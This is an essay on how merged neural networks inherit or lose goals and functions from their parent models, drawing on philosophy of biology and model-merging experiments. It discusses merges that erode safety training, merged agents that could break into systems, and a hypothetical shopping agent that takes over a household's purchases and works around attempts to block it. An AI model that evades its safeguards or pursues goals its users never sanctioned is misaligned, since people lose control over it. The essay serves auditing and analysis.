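The dominant-parent rule gives an acceptable answer when both shopping agents learned to buy cheaply, but it fails when B learned to keep records. If A has more influence, the rule implies that keeping accurate records is not one of the merged network's goals, no matter how well the network keeps them.

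When the parents have opposite goals, the rule makes the merge's goal change too abruptly. If mixing weight measures influence, the merge's goal is to pay the lowest price when A's share is 51% and the highest price when it is 49%. Yet the two merges have almost the same weights and would probably shop in much the same way.

It's also unclear how to measure influence. In the toy network, A has twice B's mixing weight, but ⅔ of A's task vector has a length of 1.49 and ⅓ of B's has a length of 1.37, so they move the base model by similar distances. Measuring effects on behaviour doesn't always separate the parents' influence either. When Rame and colleagues merged two image generators trained for different tastes, giving 10% or 20% of the weight to the second parent improved the score on the first parent's reward.

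The shared-base rule has a different fault. It gives the same goals to every merge descended from the same base, so a merge of two thrifty agents would have the same goals as a merge of two agents that overcharge. If the base model learned only to predict text, on Butlin's account it has no goals to pass on.

The walking robots' base had its own goal, since it was pretrained on a reward of speed minus 0.1 times effort. Suppose a merged walker can run at speed 5 with effort 5, or at speed 3.5 with effort 1. The faster gait scores higher on the base's reward, by 4.5 to 3.4. An equal mixture of the parents' rewards is speed minus 0.5 times effort, and on that the slower gait scores higher, by 3.0 to 2.5. It seems odd to call the slower gait a failure because it scores lower on a reward that fine-tuning replaced.

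The base model's training history matters for abilities that neither parent's fine-tuning changed, such as grammar. This suggests assigning histories to parts of the merged network rather than to the whole.

### Inheriting a trait when every weight changes

The trait-by-trait rule works best for compatible outcomes. If the merge got its ability to find low prices from A and its ability to keep records from B, each ability keeps the function it had in that parent. But averaging changes nearly every weight, so the merge doesn't inherit a price-finding part from A intact.

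A foal's heart isn't made from its mother's heart either, but biologists can still treat the two as the same organ. Griffiths discusses how in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*. On one approach, two parts are the same if they are instances of the same developmental process at some level of description, even if they differ at lower levels. Some species of mole vole have lost the Y chromosome and the gene that normally starts male development, but biologists still count their male characteristics as the same as those of other mammals. A price-finding circuit might likewise be the same circuit in A and in the merge, although its weights differ.

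In animals, development explains why the same organ appears in each generation. For a merge, the explanation has to come from how weight changes combine. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, describe a property that would provide one, called weight disentanglement. A network has this property if each task vector changes the network's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Writing f(x; W) for the output that weights W give on input x, the definition for two tasks with no inputs in common is:

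- f(x; W₀ + s₁T₁ + s₂T₂) = f(x; W₀ + s₁T₁) on inputs from task 1
- f(x; W₀ + s₁T₁ + s₂T₂) = f(x; W₀ + s₂T₂) on inputs from task 2
- f(x; W₀ + s₁T₁ + s₂T₂) = f(x; W₀) on all other inputs

For example, suppose the toy network multiplies its two weights by two input numbers and adds the results. Task 1 uses only the first input number, task 2 uses only the second, and there are no other inputs. If the task vectors were (2, 0) and (0, 4), adding both to the base (2, 1) would give (4, 5), which would match each parent on its own task. The actual task vectors, (2, 1) and (−1, 4), give (3, 6). On the input (1, 0), A outputs 4 but the merge outputs 3, because B's training interfered by lowering the first weight by 1.

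Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured interference by comparing a merge's predictions with those of each single-task model on images from that model's task, then adding the two shares of images on which the predictions differed. If the predictions differed on 5% of one task's images and 10% of the other's, the error would be 0.15. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the error was small near the base weights and grew when the scaling numbers went above 1. Networks with random weights lacked the property, so pretraining seems to produce it.

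With eight task vectors added together, a small version of CLIP kept on average 76.5% of the specialised models' accuracy, and a larger version kept 88.8%. Fine-tuning a linearised version, whose outputs change in direct proportion to changes in its weights, raised these figures to 85.4% and 93.5%.

Weight disentanglement could support the trait-by-trait rule for a grocery shopper and an electronics shopper, whose requests don't overlap, but not for opposed parents trained on the same requests. The merged network would have to match both parents' outputs on those requests, which is possible only if the parents behave identically on them.

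### Whether a direction in weight space can have a function

A task vector has a direction and a length in weight space. One could argue that it also has a function, because feedback shaped A's task vector according to its effect on the prices A paid. This is roughly the kind of history that Shea's account requires. A task vector has effects only when added to a suitable base model, just as a gene has effects only inside a cell, so this dependence isn't a serious objection.

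A harder problem is that different pairs of task vectors can add up to the same merged weights, so only the training record can show which pair was actually used. Someone who thinks that history is part of what gives a network its functions can accept this.

But an inherited function must also belong to some identifiable part of the merged network. A stopped heart counts as malfunctioning because it is still recognisably a heart. If adding A's task vector no longer makes the merged network look for low prices, the network may have no identifiable price-finding part, even though the vector was included in the sum. It therefore seems reasonable to attribute an inherited function to a direction when the network is close to weight disentangled, so that adding the vector still has roughly the effect for which training favoured it. Otherwise, an investigator should look for a surviving circuit.

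### A mule's heart

When both parents learned to buy cheaply, the trait-by-trait rule doesn't require a choice between them. A mule, the offspring of a horse and a donkey, is nearly always sterile, so there is no line of mules in which selection could have favoured good hearts. Its heart still has the function of pumping blood, because selection in both parents' lineages favoured hearts that pump. We don't need to know which parent contributed more. Similarly, if both parents' training favoured finding low prices, that can be the function of the merge's price-finding circuit even if no experiment can separate their contributions.

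The mule analogy has limits. A mule's heart develops using whole genes from both parents, and an embryo whose heart fails will die. A merge undergoes no comparable test while someone calculates its weights. Horses and donkeys also inherited their hearts from a common ancestor, so much of the relevant selection happened before the lineages split. If two agents learned to find low prices only during separate fine-tuning runs, they are more like two species that evolved a similar organ independently. The agents may then have different price-finding circuits, and averaging them could damage both.

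A mule's heart is also no help with opposed outcomes, since neither lineage selected hearts for not pumping.

### Fusing people with conflicting desires

In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Parfit imagined two people, with some conflicting desires, whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. A single person wakes up who seems to remember both lives. Parfit suggested that compatible desires would coexist in this person. If one had planned to visit Venice and the other Padua, the new person would plan to visit both. Opposed desires of equal strength would cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative voter would become a floating voter. If one desire were stronger, it would survive in a weaker form.

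The joint rule can quantify this suggestion by treating the merge's goal as a weighted sum of its parents' rewards. Suppose A's reward is −p and B's is p, where p is the price. With equal weights, the sum is ½(−p) + ½p = 0, so the merge has no goal concerning price. With weights of ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B, the sum is −⅓p, a weaker preference for low prices than A's. For an agent that cares only about price, the best purchase is the same under −⅓p as under −p, so the weaker preference matters only when price competes with something else, such as quality.

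This version of the rule has some experimental support. In the image-captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues looked for the best merge for a user who weighted two rewards in a given proportion. Mixing the models in that proportion was close to optimal, so the merges behaved roughly as if they had been trained on the combined reward. But when Tsoi and Dönmez merged models trained for neighbouring balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, the results did not consistently match a model trained directly for the balance in between.

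The weighted sum also depends on the units of the rewards. If A's developers counted the price in pence and B's counted it in pounds, A's reward would dominate the sum, even though the choice of units need not change how either agent shops. Anyone using the rule therefore needs to put the rewards on a common scale first.

For a historical account, a more basic objection is that no training run used the combined reward. The joint rule can avoid this objection by attributing both goals to the merged network instead of a blend. A purchase at a middling price would then partly fail by both standards. Attributing both goals resembles Garson's view that one trait can have conflicting functions, and it stays closer to what happened in training than a blend does.

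Parfit's case differs from a merge. Opposed training doesn't always cancel, as the merge of the helpful and harmless parents showed. A fused person could also remember both lives and think about which desires to keep, whereas a merge doesn't remember its parents' training. And Parfit used fusion to argue that survival can be a matter of degree, not to decide whose past determines a person's aims. It would be strange to say the floating voter is failing to vote Labour, but a historical account might imply something similar about a merge.

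Parfit (1987) later answered Gillett's objection that fusion is hard even to imagine. Merged networks exist, so they don't face this objection. But Parfit also warned in his reply that our concepts may fail to apply once we remove the natural facts they presuppose, and this warning does apply to merged networks. People developed the concept of a goal for humans and other animals, each of which has a single life. There may therefore be no definite answer to which goal an evenly balanced merge of opposed agents has.

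### The purpose of whoever made the merge

Things can also have functions because someone made them for a purpose. The first zipper was for fastening things, even though no earlier zippers had existed for selection to act on. A merged network is often the first of its kind, so a theory based on purposes has an advantage over one based on selection.

Philosophers disagree about how the functions of artefacts relate to those of organisms. *Artifacts and organisms* considers a popular proposal that selected effects explain organisms' functions while intentions explain artefacts' functions, and argues for a new theory. Philosophers also dispute whether an artefact needs an intentional maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sharp shell used to scrape hides can be as informative about a culture as a flint scraper made for the job.

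*Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) understands artefacts through use plans, which are roughly plans for achieving something with an object. On this approach, the instructions published with a merged model could matter more to its function as a tool than its training histories do.

The maker's-purpose rule gives a clear answer in all three shopping cases. If someone merges the opposed agents to get one that pays a fair price, the merged agent is a tool for paying fair prices, and it fails as a tool when it overpays. This holds even if one parent was mislabelled and never learned what the maker thought it had learned.

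A tool's function isn't necessarily its goal. Breeders produce mules to carry loads, but a mule that refuses to move fails to serve their purpose without failing at anything it was trying to do. Butlin discusses a related challenge to Dretske from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked why agency should require learning and not just design. One reply is that if design were enough, a thermostat would be an agent, because its designer gave it an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself and suggests adding that agents need some independence from what their designers knew. A maker's purpose can't provide that independence, so an investigator should record the purpose but not treat it as the merge's own goal.

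### No ancestor at all

The no-ancestor rule is least plausible when one parent's mixing weight is 99.9%, because the merge is then almost a copy of that parent, and a workable account has to let copies inherit goals. The rule also gives the wrong result for a merge that is identical to a network trained jointly for one step.

It's more attractive when the parents are opposed, because their histories support incompatible answers. Someone who accepts it can still use a different notion of function. Garson contrasts selected effects with causal roles, where a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the system that researchers want to explain. For example, biologists studied the eyespots on butterfly wings to learn how they help butterflies survive now. The eyespots draw attacks away from vital organs. An investigator could study a merge's price-finding circuit in the same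 way without knowing where it came from.

Causal roles are less useful for judging failure. If a damaged circuit makes the merge choose expensive items, researchers could describe the circuit's causal role as making the merge overpay. To call this a mistake, they need another standard, which could come from history, the maker's purpose or the merge's other dispositions.

### Inherited behaviour that is not a function

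When Zhou and Rodolà merged a medical model with a financial one, the merged model kept most of the broad misalignment that its parents shared. It inherited this behaviour from both parents, but the behaviour was not a function of either.

A trait is inherited if it comes from an ancestor, but whether it has a function depends on why it is there. A mule's heart inherits its thumping sound from both parents, but thumping isn't its function. Similarly, fine-tuning strengthened certain patterns because they reproduced bad medical or financial advice. Harmful answers to general questions did nothing to lower the loss, since the training data contained no such questions. These answers were a side effect in each parent, and inheriting a side effect from two parents doesn't make it a function.

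One might reply that the behaviour had a function in the base model, which already contained patterns for imitating reckless speakers. Pretraining probably favoured those patterns because they helped to predict what such speakers write. Their function would then be to predict text, not to harm users. The behaviour is equally dangerous whether or not it has a function, so an auditor should test for it in either case.

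### Verdicts on the three cases

No rule works well in every case. The trait-by-trait rule is the best starting point when experiments can separate what each parent supplied, and it allows a trait to have more than one source. When the parents' training shaped the same trait in opposed ways, it seems better to apply the joint rule and list both standards than to choose one or assume a blend. The table assigns functions to circuits and goals to the whole merged network, and all its verdicts assume that the relevant circuits survive merging.

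| Account | Both parents learned to buy cheaply | One learned to buy cheaply, the other to keep records | One learned to lower prices, the other to raise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Finding low prices is a function | Each circuit has the function that explains its presence | Both functions, if each effect explains why some circuit is there |
| Selected effects (Millikan, Neander) | The same function from both parents, if the circuits count as reproductions and beat alternatives | One function from each parent, on the same conditions | Conflicting functions in separate circuits; unclear for one blended circuit |
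| Buller's weak theory | As for selected effects, but without the need for rivals | As for selected effects, but without the need for rivals | As for selected effects, but without the need for rivals |
| Garson's generalised theory | Probably the same function, though the circuit persisted in the parents and not in the merge | Probably one function from each parent, with the same doubt | One circuit may have two conflicting functions, with the same doubt |
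| Shea | Finding low prices is a function | Finding low prices and keeping records are both functions | Both functions, with no rule for ranking them |
| Butlin | Buying cheaply is probably a goal | Probably both goals, but only one if the other parent learned by imitation | Open: two conflicting goals, a blend or no definite goal |
| *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* | Good evidence of a motive to buy cheaply | Evidence of both motives, but little about which takes priority | Weak evidence of what the merge will do; test it directly |

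## Judging behaviours that no parent had

In all three shopping cases, the merge does something that at least one parent learned to do. But merges sometimes behave in ways that no parent does, and this is a problem for historical accounts.

### How a merge can do something new

Suppose a network contains a unit that fires when its input is above 1, and the network adds a warning to its answer only when the unit fires. The unit's input is 0 in the base model, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.6 in both parent A and parent B, so neither parent gives the warning. Adding the two task vectors at full strength raises the input to 1.2, so the merged network gives the warning. A weighted average of the parents leaves the input at 0.6, whatever the mixing weights, so that merged network doesn't give the warning.

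Whether the behaviour exists therefore depends on the merge rule. With task arithmetic, the input is 1.2 × s, where s is the scaling number, so the warning appears once s passes about 0.83. A developer who tested the merge at s = 0.8 and released it at s = 0.9 would not have seen the warning in testing.

Averaging can also create new behaviour. Suppose an input x passes through two weights in a row, u and v, so the output is u × v × x, and both weights start at 0. Parent A's training raises u to 1, and parent B's training raises v to 1. Each parent still outputs 0 because its other weight is still 0. Averaging the parents equally sets both weights to 0.5, so the merged network outputs 0.25x.

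Adapters add another way for this to happen. The usual kind, LoRA, stores its weight change as the product of two smaller matrices. *LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes merging the products from merging the smaller matrices before multiplying them. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, one adapter might store 4 × 1 and the other 1 × 4, so each would change a weight by 4. Averaging the products also gives 4. Averaging the factors first gives 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, a larger change than either parent made, because it also multiplies part of one adapter by part of the other.

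### Combining two skills

Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether a merged model could do tasks that need a skill from each parent. They merged two adapters for the base model Llama-7b, one trained on mathematics and the other on coding. Their main test was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school-style word problems with unusually large numbers, such as pies cut into 425,558 pieces. The model writes a short program for each problem, and a computer runs it to get the answer.

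| | Without the coding adapter | With the coding adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the mathematics adapter | 5.91% | 8.04% |
| With the mathematics adapter | 14.18% | 21.11% |

A single adapter trained on both datasets scored 18.8%. The merge also gained more over the base model than the two parents' combined gains, from which Prabhakar and colleagues argue that it solved some problems neither parent could. The mathematics parent solved 8.27% more of the problems than the base model, and the coding parent 2.13% more, so together they solved at most 16.31%. The merge solved 21.11%, which leaves at least 4.8%, or about 63 problems, that neither parent solved.

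This argument assumes that the parents still solved everything the base model had solved. Without that assumption, the two parents could have solved up to 14.18 + 8.04 = 22.22% of the problems between them, and the merged model might not have solved any problem that neither parent could. Comparing the models problem by problem would show whether it did.

Even if the merge did solve new problems, it may not have needed a new skill. Each problem takes two steps, planning the solution and writing a correct program. Suppose the mathematics adapter makes only the first step more reliable and the coding adapter only the second. The mathematics adapter multiplied the base model's 5.91% success rate by 2.40, and the coding adapter multiplied it by 1.36. Applying both factors gives a predicted rate of 19.3%, fairly close to the 21.11% that the merge achieved. Most of the surprising gain is therefore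 what we would expect when a task requires two skills the parents already had.

The prompt also helped the merged model. It contained eight worked examples of solving word problems with programs, which showed how to combine the two skills. In addition, Prabhakar and colleagues trained the mixing weights for each layer on a small sample of both parents' data, which worked better than a plain average with every weight set to ½.

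They found similar benefits from combining reading comprehension with biomedical knowledge, and instruction following with knowledge of a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual. Results were less consistent when the two "skills" were different ways of laying out a prompt. With three layouts, every merged model did worse than one trained on all the data together.

### When the pieces don't combine

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested a simpler combination and got a much worse result. One adapter learned who was married to whom, and another learned where each spouse lived. The facts were false or about invented people, so the base model couldn't already know them. When asked where a person's spouse lived, the combined model answered fewer than 10% of questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step. Adding a third adapter, trained on the two-step question itself, helped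 larger models a good deal when the names were familiar.

They also prove that, in a simplified one-layer network, adding two such adapters won't combine the facts. Each adapter changes the output for inputs that resemble its own training prompts. A question about the home of Zint's spouse partly resembles both kinds of prompt, so the network produces a mixture of the two adapters' answers instead of using the first answer to look up the second.

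The two results are compatible. Llama-7b could already solve some word problems by writing programs, and its prompt showed how. Nothing comparable supported the invented marriages. Chen and colleagues conclude that combining adapters doesn't work for new tasks unless the fine-tuning data already represent those tasks. Given the mathematics and coding result, that seems too strong as a general rule, but it is a good reason to look for the task in the parents' training data before calling a behaviour new.

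### Task analogies

An earlier kind of merge aimed at new abilities more directly. Ilharco and colleagues used analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" to build a task vector for a task without training on it. For pictures of kings, the formula was:

T(king) = T(queen) + T(man) − T(woman)

Researchers fine-tuned the image model CLIP separately on about 50 pictures each of queens, men and women. CLIP already knew the ordinary names, so they taught it to label each category "something", a name it would not otherwise use. The combined network had seen no kings during fine-tuning, but the largest version labelled all the kings "something", up from none before. The smallest version labelled 30% of them that way. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about one percentage point in both versions.

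The published comparison is with the original CLIP, not with the three fine-tuned parents. A parent that learned to call queens "something" might well do the same for kings, in which case the behaviour would not be new in the sense used here.

In another test, the researchers combined a model trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones with task vectors from unlabelled Amazon and Yelp text. Accuracy on Yelp reviews rose from 88.6% to 89.9% for a small language model and from 95.0% to 95.1% for a large one. The Amazon parent could already do the task, so the analogy improved an existing ability.

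### Beating every parent

Many papers report merges that score higher than all their parents. Maiti and colleagues merged models that specialise in calling software tools. Their 70-billion-parameter merge scored 80.68%, against 78.56% for the best parent, and their 8-billion-parameter merge scored 76.50%, against 72.37%. The scores depended heavily on the merge rule. Equal averages of all the candidate models scored below the best parent at both sizes, and three more elaborate methods scored only about 44% on the smaller models.

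Maiti and colleagues chose their mixing weights using scores on the same benchmark, so luck may explain part of the gain. But the smaller merge also scored 38.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning that they hadn't used to choose the weights. The three parents they tested on it scored at most 34.2%.

Gains are usually smaller when nobody has picked the parents to complement each other. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, applied six merging methods to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. Only simple task arithmetic reliably beat every parent on average across 16 benchmarks, generally by less than 1%. Song and Zheng list as an open question under what conditions a merge provably beats its parents.

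A higher score doesn't imply new behaviour. Suppose parent A passes 90% of grocery tasks and 60% of electronics tasks, and parent B does the reverse. A merge that passes 85% of each beats both parents' average of 75%, even if at least one parent had already passed each task that the merge passes.

The same doubt applies to *LatentSkill* (2026), which merged two adapters for an agent in a simulated household. One held instructions for examining objects and the other for picking them up. The best merge succeeded on 25 of 31 examining tasks, including all 21 on which the examining adapter alone succeeded. But the picking adapter alone succeeded on 19 of the 31 tasks, possibly including the other four.

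*Model Merging to Evolution* comes closer to what we need because it counts only questions that every starting model got wrong. Besides the results on ARC-C and MATH, the final model correctly answered 6.32% of such questions on DROP, a reading test that requires exact answers, which leaves less room for lucky guesses. However, after merging, the method also tests random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well, so the new answers may come from this search. A fair count would give each starting model several attempts at differently worded versions of each question, and would test the merged model both before and after the search.

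### New skills, new combinations and damage

These results suggest that people might mean three different things by a new behaviour. The first is a new combination of abilities that the parents already had. If the coding parent can write the right program once it has the mathematics parent's plan, a merge that does both steps has combined old skills. The second is a new skill, which would be something that the parents can't do even with this kind of help. The third is damage, where the parents' weight changes interfere with each other and stop a mechanism from working properly, so the merge does something that neither parent did.

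*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* describes a finance and mathematics merge that shows both combination and damage. The merge correctly answered a question about two figures in a table, which both parents had got wrong. The next question was what percentage revenue would grow by if it went from $1,114 million to a hypothetical $2,000 million. The mathematics parent gave the correct answer, 79.5%. The finance parent ignored the hypothetical figure and answered 5.66%. The merge rescaled the first figure for no good reason and answered 0.81%. Neither parent had made this mistake, so it was as new as the merge's success on the previous question.

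Damage from merging can be hard to recognise when it removes a restraint and leaves everything else working. For example, merging can weaken the effects of safety training and may produce a fluent, capable model that complies with requests its parents would refuse.

Most of the published successes look like new combinations of the parents' skills. There is little evidence that merging creates new skills, and Zhou and Rodolà found that no merge of their activation oracles matched joint training at finding secret words. But a new combination can matter as much as a new skill. Merging an agent that can find a security flaw with one that can write working attack code might produce an agent that can break into systems, even if neither parent could.

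### Hybrids outside their parents' range

Biologists have studied similar novelty in hybrids. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* (Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick, 2012) discusses hybrids with traits outside the range of both parent populations, including sunflowers that thrive in extreme habitats and very large crosses between lions and tigers.

In their simplest model, two genes affect size, and each copy of version A or version B adds x. One parent species is AAbb and the other is aaBB, so every individual has two size-increasing copies and a size of 1. Their first-generation offspring are AaBb, which also have two such copies and so the same size. When these offspring interbreed, some of the next generation are AABB, with a size of 1 + 2x, and some are aabb, with a size of 1 − 2x.

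The threshold example works in the same way. The base model resembles aabb, each parent has one of the two increases, and adding the task vectors gives the merge both, like AABB. An average resembles the first generation, which has half of each parent's increase and ends up no different from the parents.

In other models, the genes interact, so A and B together have a helpful or harmful effect that neither has alone. Dittrich-Reed and Fitzpatrick call the successful hybrids "hopeful monsters" and the sterile or unviable ones "hopeless monsters".

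Ordinary parts can also combine into something new. Parnell and Hulsey, in *Hybridization produces novelty*, simulated hybrids between species of cichlid fish from Lake Malawi whose jaws have different proportions but move in similar ways. In most of the simulated crosses, some second-generation hybrids had jaw movements outside the parents' range, even though each of their jaw parts was within it. Suppose, for example, that movement depends on one length divided by another. A species with lengths of 4 and 2 and a species with lengths of 6 and 3 both have a ratio of 2, but a hybrid that inherits the 6 and the 2 has a ratio of 3.

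Every circuit in a merge might look like one from a parent while the merge as a whole does something new, so examining the circuits one at a time could miss the new behaviour.

### The first appearance of a trait

Hybrids and mutants raise the same philosophical problem as merges. Buller imagines a male born with a mutation that gives him "killer" sperm, which destroy the sperm of rival males. The mutation helps him have more offspring, and his sons inherit it. Killing rival sperm is a function in the sons, who have killer sperm partly because such sperm killed rival sperm in their father, but not in the father himself, who has them only by luck.

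A trait has no selected function when it first appears, however useful it is. A function is meant to help explain why a trait is present, and a trait's effects can't explain why it first appeared.

The same applies to a merge. When the unit in the threshold example fires for the first time, no earlier firing has helped to keep it there. The behaviour also lacks a function on Shea's account, because no feedback has stabilised it, and on Butlin's, because no learning has favoured the outcome it brings about. A defender of historical accounts can accept this conclusion, look for a function in the merge's parts, or wait for the behaviour to acquire one.

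### Is the behaviour an accident?

The simplest response is to treat a new behaviour as an accident, like a nose's ability to hold up glasses. This is clearly right when the behaviour results from damage. For example, the finance merge rescaled a revenue figure for no reason, and no theory of goals should count that as a success.

But an accident in this sense can still be reliable, because the same parents merged by the same formula produce the same behaviour every time. It can also be complex and well suited to its circumstances, because training shaped the parts. The first killer sperm arose by accident, but they kill rival sperm as effectively in the father as in his sons. If a merge skilfully breaks into a computer system, saying that nobody selected it for doing so is true but not very informative.

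### Can the whole inherit a function from its parts?

Another response is that the parts keep the functions they had in the parents, and the new behaviour gets a function from them. Buller argues that functions "trickle in" from a complex trait to the parts it needs. If selection favoured an eye because it could see, each hereditary part that the eye needs for seeing has a function too. This reasoning doesn't obviously work from the parts to the whole, because the eye's parts helped to produce something that had already been useful, and a new behaviour hasn't been useful yet.

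Millikan's theory handles such behaviours better because it includes what she calls derived functions. A chameleon's skin can take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. The pattern still has the function of matching the background, because the mechanism that produced it was selected for matching skin to background. Similarly, training may have given the mathematics parent a mechanism for planning solutions and the coding parent a mechanism for turning plans into programs. If both mechanisms survive in the merged model, a program it writes can have the derived function of solving the problem, even when no parent could have written that program.

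This works well for new combinations, but not for the threshold unit. The unit was silent in both parents, so its input of 0.6 had no effect on their behaviour through that unit. Feedback can't have favoured the input for an effect it never had. The input must have been a side effect of other changes, so the merge's warning has no function to derive from.

For goals, the corresponding idea is that the new behaviour is another way of pursuing an inherited goal. Suppose the merge of the thrifty shopping agent and the record-keeping one starts taking over all of a household's shopping. It cancels subscriptions that people set up elsewhere and discourages them from going to shops. Neither parent did this, but it could serve both inherited goals, since buying everything in one place can earn discounts and makes the records complete.

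Researchers could test this explanation by creating situations in which taking over the shopping raises prices and makes the records less accurate. If the merged model stops taking over, it was probably doing so as a means to its inherited goals. If it continues, and finds new ways to take over when researchers block the old ones, those goals don't explain its behaviour.

### Can it acquire a function later?

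A new behaviour can also acquire a function after it first appears. Killing rival sperm becomes a function in the sons, and a hybrid sunflower's tolerance of a harsh habitat becomes a function once it has helped the plant's descendants survive there. A merged network's new behaviour could acquire a function in the same way if developers keep and copy the network because of that behaviour, or train it further in ways that reward the behaviour.

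This response is plausible for functions, but it has odd results for identical files. In Buller's story, the father never gets the function that his sons have. By the same reasoning, if developers copy a merge because it gives useful warnings, warning would be a function of the copies but not of the original, even though their weights are identical. Garson's account avoids this, at least if the original competes with other merges for a place on the developers' servers, because it can then gain the function by persisting better than they do.

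The developers' reason for keeping the merge also matters. If they keep the shopping merge because it finds low prices, its habit of taking over the household's shopping may spread to thousands of computers as a side effect, just as a heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood. The habit wouldn't have a function, even if it were common and persistent.

### What depends on calling it a goal

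Suppose the shopping merge keeps taking over purchases even when this is expensive and ruins its records. It plans ahead, works around obstacles and resumes after interruptions. On a strictly historical account, taking over the shopping isn't its goal, because no learning in its past favoured that outcome.

A defender could point out that persistence isn't enough for a goal. A moth may circle a lamp all night, but it isn't trying to circle lamps. Its navigation has gone wrong in surroundings its ancestors never met. Some of a merge's apparent new pursuits may be similar. But a moth doesn't switch to another route to the lamp when someone closes the window, or wait for the window to reopen. The more a merge adapts its methods to reach a single outcome, the less it resembles the moth.

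Denying that such a pursuit is a goal causes practical problems. Auditors who list possible goals from the parents' training records would leave it out, although it is the one that nobody intended or has tested for. It would also be difficult to describe what the merge is doing. If its only goals are low prices and accurate records, it is failing at both, and someone might try to fix it by making it better at comparing prices. That would probably not stop it from taking over the shopping, and might make it better at doing so.

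Counting every odd behaviour as a goal also causes a problem. The finance merge would then have had the goal of rescaling revenue figures, and the word "goal" would no longer help to pick out the behaviours that will persist despite attempts to block them.

Someone who holds a historical account could keep the word "goal" for outcomes that past learning favoured and use another word, such as "pursuit", for the rest. This is consistent, but auditors would have to look for pursuits as carefully as for goals, and for the same reasons. The distinction would help them trace where an aim came from, but not predict how the merge will behave. On accounts that ignore history, the new pursuit can count as a goal as soon as it passes tests like these, and that seems the better description in this case. The historical account is more convincing for the functions of parts, where it separates what a part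 is for from its lucky effects, than for the goals of a whole system that is already acting on them.

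## Judging behaviours that merging weakens or cancels

Merging can also remove behaviours. Suppose parent A's task vector is (3, 1) and parent B's is (−3, 2). Their sum is (0, 3), so the first weight returns to its value in the base model. If one of A's behaviours depends on that weight having changed, the merged model won't show that behaviour.

Merging large networks rarely cancels a behaviour completely, because a behaviour normally depends on many weights and the parents' changes conflict in only some of them.

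### Four ways for a behaviour to disappear

Suppose A warns users about dangerous doses of medicine, and a merge of A and B doesn't. In A, a circuit adds 2 to an internal score when a question mentions a dose, and the network gives a warning when the score is above 1. At least four things could have happened in the merge:

- The circuit is gone. B's training made the opposite changes to the same weights, so nothing adds to the score.
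- The circuit is outweighed. It still adds 2, but a separate circuit from B subtracts 1.5, which leaves 0.5.
- The circuit needs a rare trigger. Merging weakened it, so it adds 0.8 for most questions about doses and 1.6 for questions that closely resemble A's training data.
- The circuit is damaged. It still detects doses, but its output now goes to the wrong place and makes the network more likely to answer in French.

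An auditor who asks ordinary questions about doses gets no warning in any of these cases. But if B's circuit only outweighs the one that produces the warnings, anything that later weakens B's circuit could bring the warnings back. A harmful behaviour that is only outweighed could return in the same way.

### Subtracting a task vector

Developers sometimes cancel a behaviour on purpose by subtracting a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large to produce toxic text, which it did 57% of the time. Subtracting its task vector from the original model cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left the toxic output rate at 4.8%, so the direction of the change mattered. They also tried training the model to do worse at predicting toxic comments, which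 removed toxic output completely but raised perplexity above 10 billion, so the model could no longer write.

Subtraction had similar success with image classifiers. In the largest version of CLIP, it lowered average accuracy on eight chosen tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a general test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

These results don't show whether the original circuits are gone. GPT-2 learned to produce toxic text in pretraining, not in the fine-tuning run whose task vector the researchers subtracted. The subtraction may have erased the circuits formed in pretraining, or it may have added an opposing effect that outweighs theirs.

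The toxic parent's training favoured toxic text, but subtracting its contribution makes the merge avoid such text. On a historical account, the merge didn't get the function of avoiding toxic text from this parent, because the parent's training never favoured avoiding it. The avoidance is easier to explain as the purpose of the developers who did the subtraction.

Subtraction doesn't always work this well. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtraction couldn't effectively reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming other abilities. The paper attributes this to a component that the toxic task vector shares with task vectors for unrelated material, such as physics books and Roman novels. If the toxic vector were (2, 3) and the unrelated vectors all contained (2, 0), subtracting the whole toxic vector would also reverse whatever (2, 0) does. Subtracting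 only the unshared part, (0, 3) in this example, reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

### Directions for sycophancy and other traits

Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to personality traits. *Personality Vector* (2025) fine-tuned models on dialogue that showed each of the Big Five traits from psychology, then added the resulting vectors to other models.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, find directions for traits without any fine-tuning. They prompt a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, record its average internal activity in each case, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction s in the network's activity. They then change a weight matrix W as follows:

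W + αsrᵀ

Here α sets the strength of the change, and r is a list with one number for each input to the matrix. For an input x, the change adds α(r·x)s to the output. The researchers choose r so that r·x is positive for the average input. For example, if α = 0.5, s = (0, 1), r = (2, 1) and x = (1, 1), then r·x is 3 and the second output rises by 1.5. Subtracting the change lowers it by 1.5.

One of their traits was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A judge model scored it from 0 to 100:

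| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, original model | 3.60 | 4.35 |
| Ordinary questions, direction added | 94.64 | 89.78 |
| Prompt that encourages sycophancy, original model | 92.06 | 64.72 |
| Same prompt, direction subtracted | 14.62 | 3.14 |
| Same prompt, ordinary task vector subtracted | 32.29 | 10.48 |

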